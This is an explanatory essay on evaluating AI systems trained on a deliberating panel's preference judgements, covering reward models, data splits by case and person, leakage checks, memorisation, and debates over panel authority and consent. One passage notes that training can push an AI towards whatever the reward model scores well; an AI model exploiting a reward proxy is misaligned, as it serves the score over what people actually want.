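# Testing whether an AI trained on a small deliberating panel's judgements generalises

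## How a panel's judgements become an AI's behaviour

A deliberating panel is a small group of people who discuss how an AI should respond to particular prompts. Developers then train the AI on the panel's judgements. The members may be experts in a field, people the AI affects, or citizens chosen by lot. They can discuss only a limited number of prompts, but the AI will answer many others, mostly from people outside the panel. The AI generalises to the extent that what it learned from the panel also holds for those prompts and people. Success with new prompts does not guarantee success with new people, so each needs its own test.

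Small groups already do work of this kind. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 workshops held between January and April 2024 in partnership with OpenAI. Nine clinical mental-health experts sorted example chatbot queries, deliberated over how to label them, and drafted and voted on rules for the chatbot's answers. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger study, with 3,211 participants in the United Kingdom in 746 small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question, a language model wrote statements that the whole group might accept, and each member rated the statements.

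### Judging, discussing and judging again

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it then tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased ones. Developers use human judgements to change how it responds, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method suits teaching qualities that people can recognise but would struggle to write down as a rule.

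The panel judges cases, each consisting of a prompt and candidate responses. For example, someone might ask whether to confront a parent about drinking. One response sets out the options and leaves the choice open, while the other recommends a conversation and suggests how to begin it. Neither response is wrong. When OpenAI released CoVal, a dataset of criteria that members of the public wrote for prompts like this one, it described people as weighing neutrality against guidance, empathy against directness and caution against helpfulness.

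An evaluator is anyone who judges such a case, and a panellist is an evaluator who sits on the panel. In a simple design, each panellist judges the cases alone, discusses them with the rest of the panel, and then judges them alone again. The AI is trained on the second set of judgements. The first set is worth keeping because without it nobody can tell what the discussion changed.

Each judgement enters the training data as one row containing the prompt, the response the panellist preferred and the one they rejected. The row should also record who made the judgement. Ordinary RLHF doesn't use this information, but Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that it is easy to add, since an anonymous number for each person is enough. If the panel talks in separate groups, a second number can record the group just as easily.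 Without these labels, a developer cannot later separate one person's judgements from another's, which most of the useful tests require.

### An invented panel of twelve

In this invented example, twelve panellists sit at three tables of four. They have 200 cases, each with one prompt and two responses. Every panellist judges every case before the discussion and again after it, so each round produces 12 × 200 = 2,400 judgements, 800 from each table. Only the 2,400 judgements made after discussion go into training.

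That is a small dataset for the field. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines a standard pipeline that ends with 100,000 to 500,000 compared pairs, with three human evaluators per pair if people rather than a language model judge them. The invented panel judges only 200 pairs, but all twelve members judge each one. Its judgements therefore show a lot about how these twelve people divide on a given case, but much less about the range of prompts an AI will receive.

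The same pipeline discards any pair on which fewer than 70% of evaluators agree. With three evaluators per pair, this keeps only unanimous judgements, since two out of three is 67%. With twelve panellists, it would keep a case that split nine to three and drop one that split eight to four. Discarding close cases produces cleaner training data, but those may well be the cases the panel was convened to discuss. The remaining judgements are also easier to predict, so an accuracy figure means little without knowing whether the developers filtered the cases first.

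### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it is commonly a language model with a small extra layer on top, which reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The panellists supplied no numbers, only choices between two responses. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

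P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are the two responses. The reward model gives them the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′). P is the probability that an evaluator prefers y to y′. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1, and a large negative one gives a probability close to 0.

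Suppose the reward model scores the response that recommends a conversation at 1.2 and the response that leaves the choice open at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an evaluator will prefer the first response. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the panellists' choices as probable as possible. For each judgement, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the panellist's choice. If the model gives the first response a probability of 0.69, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37 when the panellist prefers that response and −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17 when the panellist prefers the second. The procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the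 dataset.

Now suppose nine of the twelve panellists prefer the first response and three prefer the second. The score difference that best fits this case alone is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because σ(1.10) = 0.75 and nine is 75% of twelve. The three dissenters make the difference smaller than it would be with a unanimous panel, but their view gets no separate score. Barreto and colleagues object to this. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, a system that does not distinguish between people can give everyone the majority's choice, which leaves 49% dissatisfied every time, or it can alternate, which leaves everybody dissatisfied about half the time. They propose reward models that adapt to the individual. A panel project may have good reasons to want a single answer for everyone, but it makes that choice when it adopts a standard reward model, before any testing begins.

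### Turning scores into responses

In RLHF proper, the AI produces responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This produces a behaviour policy, the trained AI's way of responding to prompts. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so training can push the AI too far towards whatever scores well. Even if a reward model predicts the panel's judgements well, training with it may produce an AI whose responses the panel would dislike, so the responses need a separate test.

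Selection is a simpler use of the same scores. The AI writes several responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that scores highest. Bakker and colleagues did this with 16 candidate statements at a time. Their reward model also took each participant's written opinion as input, so it could estimate how much each member of a group would agree with a statement. Their main system averaged these estimates over the group and kept the statement with the highest average.

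Other methods do not need a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the AI itself, making it more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the rejected one. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used DPO to train language models on the preferences of only 145 people, drawn by lot from an existing dataset to match the adult population of the United States on seven characteristics. Each person had equal weight, however many comparisons they had supplied. The participants did not deliberate, so the experiment shows how to train directly on a selected group's preferences but provides no evidence about deliberation. Testers can still give an AI trained this way a prediction test, by comparing how much training has raised the probability of each of the two responses and counting the one with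 the larger rise as the AI's choice.

A panel can also supply written rules for the AI's behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 adults in the United States to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers used the 38,252 votes to pick statements supported across different opinion groups, edited them into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. Feng and colleagues note that such rules may also influence an AI indirectly, by guiding the people who judge its responses.

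Principles have to be applied to a case before they yield a prediction. OpenAI used a reasoning model to do this when it compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Members of the public each ranked four responses to a prompt, and the reasoning model ranked the same four according to the Model Spec. Huang and colleagues made no such comparison. They acknowledge that they lacked a direct measure of whether their model's behaviour agreed with the public's preferences, and they relied on indirect evidence that it had moved towards the constitution.

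### Held-out data, overfitting and cross-validation

A reward model's high score on the judgements used to train it is little evidence that it will predict new ones well. A model with billions of parameters could memorise which response won in each of 200 cases. This would be overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data that do not recur elsewhere, so its predictions improve on the old judgements and get worse on new ones. Barreto and colleagues therefore distinguish the training loss, which is the average loss over the judgements in hand, from the generalisation loss, which is the expected loss over all the judgements one cares about. Developers can compute only the training loss, so they minimise it and hope that the generalisation loss also falls.

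Developers can estimate the second with held-out data. They set some of the judgements aside before training and afterwards check how well the model predicts them. The estimate is unbiased only if the held-out judgements had no influence on the model, including through choices such as how long to train. To compare several settings, developers need one held-out set for choosing among them and another, unused until the end, for the final score. Bakker and colleagues trained on 2,320 questions and held out two further sets, one of 300 questions on the same range of topics and one of 302 questions on topics they had excluded from training.

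Reward models overfit quickly, and Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass through the training data for this reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the same advice. It adds that, as a rule of thumb, 68–75% accuracy on held-out judgements is good, and a higher figure often means that the model has learned quirks in how people judged. Overfitting can raise a held-out score because held-out judgements often share the quirks of the training data. If the evaluators tended to favour the longer response, a model that merely measures length will do well on both sets. The 68–75% range is a practitioner's guideline for large general datasets, and a panel that has reached near agreement through discussion may really be more predictable than that. Still, developers should find out why a model scores 90% before treating the score as a success.

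Holding cases back for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when there are only 200. Cross-validation partly solves this by rotating the held-out cases. The developers of the invented panel's AI could divide the cases into five sets of 40. They would train a reward model on four of the sets, which hold 160 cases and 1,920 judgements, and test it on the 480 judgements in the fifth. They would then repeat the process with a new model for each of the other four held-out sets. Each of the 2,400 judgements would be used for testing once, always on a model that wasn't trained on that case. The average of the five scores describes the training procedure rather than any single model, since the developers would normally train the final reward model on all 200 cases.

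### What "90% accurate" leaves open

Suppose the developers report that their reward model is 90% accurate on held-out data, having correctly predicted 432 of 480 judgements. If they picked those 480 at random from the 2,400, the training data would still include nine or ten of the twelve panellists' judgements on a typical pair of responses. If the panel largely agreed after its discussion, the model could reach 90% by memorising which response the other panellists preferred, and it might be useless on a new prompt.

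If the developers had held out 40 whole cases instead, the same 432 correct predictions would be a real achievement, because the model would have had to apply what it learned from the other 160 cases to new ones. But it would still be predicting the same twelve people, whose habits of judgement it could have learned from 1,920 training examples. The result would not show how well the model predicts an unseen evaluator, meaning someone whose judgements were not used in training. To measure that, the developers would have to keep all of some panellists' judgements out of training, or recruit people from outside the panel. The model might also score 90% on that test.

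## Deciding whose future judgements the AI should predict

Before developers divide any data, they have to decide whose judgements the AI should predict. If they value the invented panel's judgements for their own sake, the AI should predict those of the twelve panellists. If they value them only as a guide to what a much larger public would think, they also have to choose between the public's current opinion and the opinion it would hold after a similar discussion. Each of these options requires different test data, and the invented panel has produced only some of it.

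### Five possible targets

The table assumes that the developers keep 40 of the 200 cases out of training.

| Whose judgements | What must be new in the test | What the invented panel can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Each panellist | The cases | 480 judgements, made after discussion, on the 40 cases |
| The panel as a body | The cases | 40 majority verdicts, but no negotiated ones |
| A fresh panel convened in the same way | The cases, the people and their discussion | An approximation: train on two tables and test on the third table's 160 judgements after discussion |
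| Members of the public who have not deliberated | The cases and the people, who must judge without discussion | An approximation: train on two tables and test on the third table's 160 judgements before discussion |
| The public as it would judge after deliberating | The cases, the people and their discussion, with people who represent the public | Nothing, unless the organisers drew the panel at random from that public |

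*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) treats a panel's verdict roughly as a simple count of its members' judgements. A developer chooses the characteristics of the people on an imaginary jury. The system then draws many juries of matching people from its dataset, predicts how each person would judge a new example, averages the predictions within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

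Real groups don't always reach the verdict that such a calculation would give. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a Montréal study in which twelve participants, split into three focus groups, rated street images alone, discussed them and then recorded a group evaluation. The group evaluations were not simple averages of the individual ratings, because participants had negotiated what the criteria meant. Developers who want to predict negotiated verdicts therefore need to record some. The invented panel recorded only individual judgements, so its developers can count a majority across the three tables but cannot know what all twelve panellists would have agreed on in one room.

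Developers also need a rule for ties, since twelve people can split six to six. In another of Mushkani's studies, residents comparing pairs of generated images could answer that neither was better, and they did so in 1,100 of 2,100 comparisons. A model that always picks one image cannot predict those answers, so developers should decide at the outset whether "neither" is part of the target.

The developers did not train on the invented panel's 2,400 judgements from before the discussion, but they did train on the same twelve people's later judgements of the same cases. Using all 2,400 to test how well the AI predicts people who have not deliberated would therefore partly measure how far the discussion moved these twelve. Keeping one table of four panellists out of training avoids this problem, but leaves only those four to stand in for the public, and all of them had agreed to join a panel.

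A new panel convened in the same way also differs from a deliberating public. If the organisers found their first twelve panellists through a university mailing list, the same method would produce more people from that list. If the AI predicted their judgements well, that would show it had learned something that holds across panels of this kind. Nobody can observe a whole public after it has deliberated, so claims about what it would conclude have to rest on panels that represent it.

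### Known evaluators and everyone else

Barreto and colleagues define two kinds of generalisation that mark the main division between these targets. In intra-user generalisation, developers try to minimise the expected loss for people whose judgements were in the training data:

E[ℓ(c(H, X, Y, Y′), Z) | H ∈ Ĥ]

In inter-user generalisation, they try to minimise it for everyone:

E[ℓ(c(H, X, Y, Y′), Z)]

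H is a person, X a prompt, and Y and Y′ two responses to it. Z is 1 if the person prefers Y and 0 if they prefer Y′. The predictor c gives a probability that this person will prefer Y, and ℓ is the loss on that prediction. E is the average over all people and cases of interest. Ĥ is the set of known evaluators, so the condition H ∈ Ĥ restricts the average to them. Both averages cover prompts and responses beyond the training data.

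"Everyone" includes the known evaluators, which matters when the population is small. Suppose the panellists make up a share q of the people of interest, and everyone counts equally. Then

inter-user loss = q × (loss for panellists) + (1 − q) × (loss for everyone else)

Suppose the model's average loss is 0.30 for panellists, equivalent to always giving their actual choice a probability of 74%. For everyone else it is 0.60, equivalent to 55%, which is barely better than a coin toss. In a hospital department of 30 people with twelve on the panel, q is 0.4 and the inter-user loss is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.48. In a town of 60,000, it is practically 0.60. The department's loss is lower only because a larger share of its members helped to train the model. Developers who want to know how well the model predicts unseen evaluators should therefore report its loss for them separately.

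The formulas leave out discussion. A panellist may prefer a different response after talking to the others, so the developers still have to decide whether Z records judgements made before or after discussion. If they use judgements made without discussion, the inter-user loss describes the public as it is, and if they use judgements made after discussion, it describes the public as it would be if everyone deliberated.

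### The average person

Barreto and colleagues write the assumption behind a standard reward model, which ignores who is judging, as

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = E[P(y preferred to y′ | x, H)]

The model's probability for a case is the average of everyone's probabilities for it. They compare this to imagining a single person whose preferences are the average of the population's. In their example, the population splits 51% to 49%, and this imaginary person is almost indifferent between the two responses, even if every real person has a firm preference.

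They measure the cost of this averaging with a simple game. A player chooses one of two responses, someone from the population then turns up at random, and the player scores a point if that person prefers the chosen response. Let z be the probability that a particular person prefers the first response. A player who has to choose before seeing who turns up can do no better than pick the more popular response every time, for an expected score of max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A player who sees the person first can pick the response that this person is more likely to prefer, for an expected score of E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The second player never does worse on average:

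E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

This holds because, for each person, max(z, 1 − z) is at least as large as both z and 1 − z, so its average is at least as large as the average of either.

If 51% of people firmly prefer the first response and 49% firmly prefer the second, z is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The player who chooses blind scores 0.51, and the player who sees the person scores 1. If instead everyone is torn and would choose the first response 51% of the time, both players score 0.51, so seeing the person gives no advantage. The population average is 0.51 in both cases, so a model that learns only the average cannot distinguish a firmly divided public from an undecided one.

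How much a model's accuracy suffers from ignoring panellists' identities depends on what it is meant to predict. On a case that splits nine to three, such a model can match at most nine of the twelve panellists, or 75%, but it can still get the majority verdict right. Barreto and colleagues conclude that ordinary practice achieves neither intra-user nor inter-user generalisation, because its loss function does not distinguish between people. This criticism is serious if the aim is to predict individuals who disagree, but it matters much less if the aim is to predict a panel's verdict. They also find that when everyone has the same preferences, a model that ignores identity does no worse and may need less training data. A panel that nearly agrees after deliberating is close to this case.

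A model that uses people's identities does not automatically do better with strangers, because it has learned nothing about them individually. Developers can give it adaptation examples, which are a few of a new person's judgements, before testing it on the rest. Predicting a person's judgements is easier with these examples than without them, so developers should say which they claim to do.

### The panel as an authority

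The developers could train the AI to predict the future judgements of the panellists or those of people outside the panel. Brown writes in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* that panels of lay citizens seek to improve both the rational justification for political decisions and public approval of them. A panel might do well at one and badly at the other.

Suppose an organisation has asked these twelve people to decide how its AI should behave, and they have reached a view after hearing the evidence and listening to one another. If an outsider disagrees with the AI, that doesn't show that the AI has learned the panel's judgements wrongly. On this view, the AI should be faithful to the panel, and it should be tested on new cases judged by the same panellists. Tuning it to suit outsiders could even undo the panel's work, because outsiders are most likely to disagree where the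 discussion changed the panellists' minds.

Treating a panel's judgements as the standard is easiest to accept when its members are experts. The nine clinicians in Feng and colleagues' mental-health workshops were there for their knowledge, and it would be odd to mark an AI down because lay people judged a clinical case differently. But there is also a case for giving lay panels this authority. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people would hear from the interested parties and decide, on behalf of a wider population, whether an organisation may use its data and on what conditions. They argue that individuals cannot study every request properly, that one person's data often reveals things about others, and that in settings such as public spaces nobody can ask everyone affected. Similarly, few people could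 study a widely used AI's behaviour in detail, and that behaviour affects people who never use the AI.

If the panel holds its authority as a body, the AI should predict the panel's verdict, and failing to predict the three dissents in a nine-to-three case should not count as an error. If the organisation wants the AI to reflect the range of views on the panel, the AI should predict each panellist's judgement.

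The weak point of this view is that the panel decided 200 cases and the AI will face many more. On a new case, the AI follows a prediction of what the panel would decide, not an actual decision. A test with known evaluators can show that such predictions are usually right, but the panel's authority would be more secure if the organisation could reconvene it. Mushkani similarly proposes standing "deliberative cells" that could recommend pausing or revising AI systems that cities use in planning. A reconvened panel can judge new cases for the test and correct the AI's wrong predictions.

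### The panel as a sample

The opposing view is that the AI should be tested only on predicting the judgements of people outside the panel, because they are almost all of the people who will live with it. The twelve panellists matter only as evidence about those people. Learning that one panellist dislikes exclamation marks can help the AI predict that panellist as much as learning a value that most people share, but it is useless to everyone else. A high score with known evaluators doesn't show which kind of thing the AI has learned.

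Sana and colleagues combined the two views. In training, they treated their panel as a "democratic jury". They then tested the model against a different group, comparing its responses with the publicly chosen rules from the study by Huang and colleagues.

A panel that starts as a representative sample of the public can stop being one when it deliberates. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Lafont (2017) uses this point to argue against letting citizen panels make binding decisions. Supporters of such panels claim that a random sample is a mirror of the public and that deliberation is a filter that turns raw opinions into considered ones. Lafont grants that the sample may be a good mirror at the start. But if the filter works, the panellists' opinions change while everyone else's stay the same, so the panel no longer mirrors the public. Basing the panel's authority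 on the quality of its judgement is no better as a democratic argument, because if quality is what counts, there is no particular reason to choose ordinary citizens over experts, or to exclude foreigners.

For Lafont, the crux is "whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule." James Fishkin, the political scientist most closely associated with Deliberative Polling, holds that a random sample that has deliberated can represent the people's considered judgements. Lafont replies that such a panel would be a usurper if it claimed to speak for people who disagree with it. A defender of panels can answer that developers have to act on some opinion, and that an informed one is a better guide than a first reaction. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, because it only measures how well the AI predicts whichever public the developers have chosen.

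Lafont also points out that even a perfect sample mirrors the public as a whole, not each person in it. On a contested question, some panellists end up in the minority despite hearing the same information and arguments as the rest. Someone who was not on the panel cannot know which side they would have joined. Predicting the majority judgement of a deliberating public, or of the panel, is therefore a different task from predicting each member's judgement.

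### When two models each win on their own target

The possible prediction targets can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the twelve panellists discuss 40 held-out cases and reach a unanimous judgement on each. The developers then recruit 50 outsiders, who judge the same cases without discussing them. On each of 30 cases, 45 outsiders agree with the panel. On each of the other ten, where discussion changed the panellists' minds, only ten outsiders agree.

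Model A predicts the panel's choice on every case, so it gets all 480 of the panellists' judgements right, but only 30 × 45 + 10 × 10 = 1,450 of the outsiders' 2,000 (72.5%). Model B predicts the outsiders' majority choice on every case, so it gets 30 × 45 + 10 × 40 = 1,750 of the outsiders' judgements right (87.5%), but only 360 of the panellists' 480 (75%).

Developers should choose Model A if they treat the panel as an authority, and Model B if they want to predict the public as it is. Model B's scores look respectable on both tests, but it is wrong on all ten cases where the discussion changed the panellists' minds. A developer who looked only at its 87.5% score with outsiders could easily and wrongly conclude that it had learned from the panel's deliberation.

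Neither result shows how the public would judge after deliberating. To find that out, the developers would need to convene a new panel, preferably several, to deliberate on the ten cases. If the new panellists change their minds in the same way, Model A has learned something that deliberation tends to produce. If they agree with the outsiders, the first panel's change of mind may have depended on who was on it, or on one persuasive person at a table.

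The same distinction applies to published scores. In Mushkani's street study, a model trained on twelve evaluators' ratings of street images accounted for 89% of the variation in their ratings of images it had not seen (an R² of 0.89). The test held out images but not evaluators, so the score is good evidence of how these twelve people would rate new streets, but not of how other Montréal residents would. The model went on to score 45,000 images for a map of the whole city, but Mushkani presents the test as a check on whether such judgements can be scaled up within limits, and does not claim that the map is a correct measure for everyone.

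### Prediction and consent

Even a model that perfectly predicted the judgements of every member of the public would not have their consent. Under the European Union's data-protection law, as Kyi and colleagues summarise it, valid consent to the use of personal data must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and to be unambiguous it requires the person to do something to show agreement. A prediction that someone would agree does not meet that requirement. Kyi and colleagues also cite a World Economic Forum report, according to which people should be able to revoke or adjust their consent, but someone whose agreement was only predicted has given no consent to revoke or adjust.

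Under a proposal called predictive consent, software would infer a person's privacy choices from data about them. One objection is that the software might be inaccurate. Better accuracy would not address the other objections, which are that the software could disempower people, would need a great deal of personal data, and would leave people unaware of what it had predicted about them.

A consent assembly avoids these problems because its members really do decide, although for other people. Lafont would still object, because she argues that even a good decision must be one that the people it binds can endorse as their own. Sana and colleagues likewise acknowledge that matching a panel to the population's demographics does not give its choices full democratic legitimacy. An organisation whose AI scores highly with unseen evaluators can therefore say that the AI predicts what people would choose,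 but not that they have approved it.

Lafont does think that a panel's disagreement with the public can be useful as a signal that the question deserves another look, provided that everyone else hears the panel's reasons and remains free to reject them. In the invented example, the developers could publish the panellists' reasons on the ten disputed cases and later ask a new group of outsiders to judge those cases. If more of the outsiders then sided with the panel, the actual public's views would have changed, and Model A's score with them would rise without further training.

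## Dividing the data by case and by person

The invented panel's judgements after its discussion form a grid with twelve rows, one for each panellist, and 200 columns, one for each case. To test a reward model, developers hold some of these cells out of training. They can hold out scattered cells, whole columns, whole rows, or the cells where certain rows and columns cross. A model has more information to use when its training data include the same panellist or the same case, so the tests differ in difficulty and support different claims.

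Biologists face the same problem when they predict which drugs act on which proteins, or which proteins regulate which genes. Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts (2013), in *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, arrange such data in a grid and group the predictions by whether the row, the column, both or neither appeared in training. They warn that testing on randomly chosen cells of the grid will generally overstate a method's overall performance.

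### Four ways to split the grid

In a random split, the developers set aside individual judgements, say 480 of the 2,400, regardless of who made them or which case they concern. A good score shows that the model can predict how a known evaluator would judge a case that other panellists have already judged.

Predicting missing judgements is useful when each person judges only some of the cases. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues use a random split on 46 datasets of text ratings. They hold out 5% of the ratings but keep every text and every evaluator in training at least once, because some of the 15 prediction methods they compare need this. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) also describes a split with the same people in the training and test sets. Every member of the invented panel judged every case, so no judgements are missing. Schrynemackers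 and colleagues point out that evaluating this kind of prediction is pointless when the table of known entries has no gaps.

For a case-held-out test, the developers remove whole columns, so the model has to predict how known evaluators judge cases that have no judgements in the training data. This test suits an organisation that treats the panel as an authority, because a good score supports the claim that the AI can extend these panellists' judgements to new prompts.

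For a person-held-out test, researchers remove each held-out person's entire row from the training data. The cases remain in training, but the test judgements come from unseen evaluators. A good score shows that the known panellists' judgements of these cases also hold for other people, but it provides no evidence about any other prompt. This result matters if the 200 cases are important in themselves, perhaps because they cover the questions an organisation receives most often.

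A doubly held-out test excludes some people and some cases from the training data, then tests the AI only on those people's judgements of those cases. This test is necessary to support the claim that an AI will predict how people outside the panel judge prompts the panel never discussed.

Suppose the developers hold out 40 cases and the four panellists at the third table. They hold out the whole table because people who talked together may have influenced one another's judgements. The grid then falls into four blocks:

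| | 160 training cases | 40 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight known panellists** | 1,280 judgements for training | 320 judgements for the case-held-out test |
| **Four unseen panellists** | 640 judgements for the person-held-out test | 160 judgements for the doubly held-out test |

All three tests use the same fitted model, so the amount of training data cannot explain a difference between their scores. The choice of table could explain one, because the four people at the third table may be harder to predict than the rest. To address this, the developers can divide the cases into five sets of 40, pair each set with each of the three tables, and train a new model for each of the 15 pairs, holding out that pair's cases and people. Over the 15 fits, every judgement appears once in the doubly held-out test, twice in the case-held-out test, four times in the person-held-out test and eight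 times in training. Each test's average score therefore covers all 2,400 judgements equally.

If running all 15 fits is impractical, the developers can run only some of the combinations, as Schrynemackers and colleagues suggest for their own grids. Five fits, each holding out a different set of cases, would test the model on 800 judgements for which both the case and the panellist were held out. Developers who want to predict only the twelve panellists should keep all of them in training and rotate only the held-out cases.

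### Why the scores belong in separate columns

New rows and new columns are not always equally hard to predict. Schrynemackers and colleagues tested a method on a simulated network of 178 regulators (proteins that switch genes on or off) and 1,565 genes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.85 when both the regulator and the gene had appeared in training, 0.86 when only the gene was new, 0.53 when only the regulator was new, and 0.55 when both were new. A single average would have hidden how much worse the method did on new regulators than on new genes.

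A panel's reward model could be just as lopsided. It might predict the known panellists well on new cases because it has learned their individual habits, but fail with everyone else. Or it might predict unseen panellists as well as known ones but fail on new cases. The developers would need more panellists in the first situation and more cases in the second.

Researchers working on personalised reward models now often report separate scores for known and unseen evaluators, but their labels don't always show how they split the data. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) describes an "instance split", with new texts, and an "annotator split", with new people. The annotator split allows the same text to appear in training and testing, so it corresponds to a person-held-out test. *LoRe* (2025) defines "seen accuracy" as accuracy for known evaluators on new response pairs, which is a case-held-out score.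 Its "unseen accuracy" is for new people, after the model has adapted to a few examples from each. The definition excludes those examples from the test pairs, but it doesn't exclude pairs that known evaluators judged in training, so readers have to check how the researchers built the data to find out whether the cases were also new.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports accuracy for seen and unseen evaluators, and an "overall" figure that is the plain average of the two. This average gives seen evaluators half the weight, whatever their share of the people the model is meant to predict.

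Developers must also decide how many people to hold out. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides people into equal seen and unseen halves, which leaves 20 for training in the smaller of its two datasets. Dividing a panel of twelve this way would leave six people for training. Holding out one table of four leaves eight, and rotating the held-out table still makes each person an unseen evaluator once.

### A predictor that only copies

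A random split can mislead badly. Suppose that the invented panel judged 120 of its 200 cases unanimously and split nine to three on the other 80. A predictor that never reads a prompt or a response could still predict each judgement by choosing whatever most of the other panellists chose for the same case in the training data. If the training data contains no other judgements of that case, it guesses.

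When the developers set aside 480 judgements at random, the training data still contain, on average, 8.8 of the other eleven panellists' judgements of each test case. The chance that all eleven are missing is less than one in 50 million. The predictor therefore almost always has something to copy. It gets the unanimous cases right, along with about nine of the twelve judgements on each divided case:

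(120 × 12 + 80 × 9) / 2,400 = 2,160 / 2,400 = 90%

| Test | Other panellists' judgements of the same case in training | Accuracy of the copying predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | About nine of eleven | About 90% |
| Case-held-out | None | 50% |
| Person-held-out | Eight | 90% |
| Doubly held-out | None | 50% |

A large reward model can do the same thing by memorising which response won each case.

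The copying predictor also scores 90% on the person-held-out test. Even when all three dissenters are among the eight known panellists, the other five outvote them, so the predictor always copies the full panel's majority choice. The score is good evidence that panellists at different tables agree about these cases, but no evidence that the model has learned anything it could apply elsewhere.

Developers can run a copying predictor on their own split before training. If it does better than guessing on supposedly new cases, some of those cases are still in the training data.

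### Near-duplicate prompts

That check finds only cases with the same label in the data. In one training case, someone asks whether to confront a parent about drinking. In a test case, someone else might ask how to talk to a father who drinks too much, with much the same choice between the two candidate responses. A model that memorised the training case would probably get the test case right, even though the developers had removed the whole column.

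Software can catch copied text by looking for shared strings of words. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that removes any training example sharing 13 consecutive words with a test prompt. Its developers checked the flagged examples by hand and found that about 23% were false alarms. Such filters also miss paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes a search that also compares meaning. The developers compared their later-stage training data with the questions in 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples. These were only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the total.

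The developers of the invented panel's AI have only 200 prompts, so they can read them all and sort them by topic. They should then keep each topic in a single set, much as Bakker and colleagues held out whole topics. If there were 20 topics with ten cases each, every set of 40 would contain four whole topics. Cases that share a prompt or a response must also stay in the same set.

Holding out whole topics keeps training material from leaking into the test, and the score then estimates how well the model does on subjects the panel never discussed. This test is too severe if the organisation expects questions only on the panel's own topics. In that case, it is enough to keep near-duplicate cases together in either the training set or the test set. A test on familiar topics is too easy if the organisation expects questions about anything.

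### What reward models memorise

Even a test with new people and new topics can share features with the training data that have little to do with anyone's values. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such features in two datasets, PRISM and Community, in which people chatted with language models and chose the responses they preferred. PRISM has about 1,400 people and 57,900 preference pairs, and the English part of Community has about 770 people and 137,000 pairs.

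The researchers trained 25 reward models on each dataset. They left each person's data out of five models and included it in the other 20, so they never divided one person's judgements between training and testing. For each pair, they then calculated

memorisation = (average probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

If the 20 models trained on a pair gave the person's actual choice an average probability of 0.9, and the other five gave it 0.6, memorisation would be 0.3. The researchers then fitted a small model to predict memorisation from features of each pair, such as the length and politeness of the responses, and used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

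In PRISM, the most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written the two responses. Its average contribution was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the strength of the person's preference and 0.20 for the length and complexity of the text. The reward models never received the language models' names, so they must have picked up differences in style. They gave higher scores to responses from the language models that people generally favoured. When someone preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had been trained on and much worse on new pairs.

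One language model wrote all the responses in Community, so this shortcut was not available. The strength of preference contributed most (0.47), followed by characteristics of the person (0.19). Those characteristics mattered mainly because the reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the rest in their English or their choice of topics, but found that almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which set out to include more people with less education. The group's second-wave recruits made up about 13% of all participants, and its first-wave recruits only about 2%.

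The researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was collected. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about language models, because education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the data cannot fully separate them. People with less education may also have had different preferences that the comparison of English and topics did not reveal. In both datasets the findings are associations, and the small model accounted for only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community. To study memorisation, the researchers trained the reward models for three passes through the data, although they were most accurate after one, so normal training may produce less memorisation. A smaller repetition on PRISM with a larger reward model gave much the same pattern.

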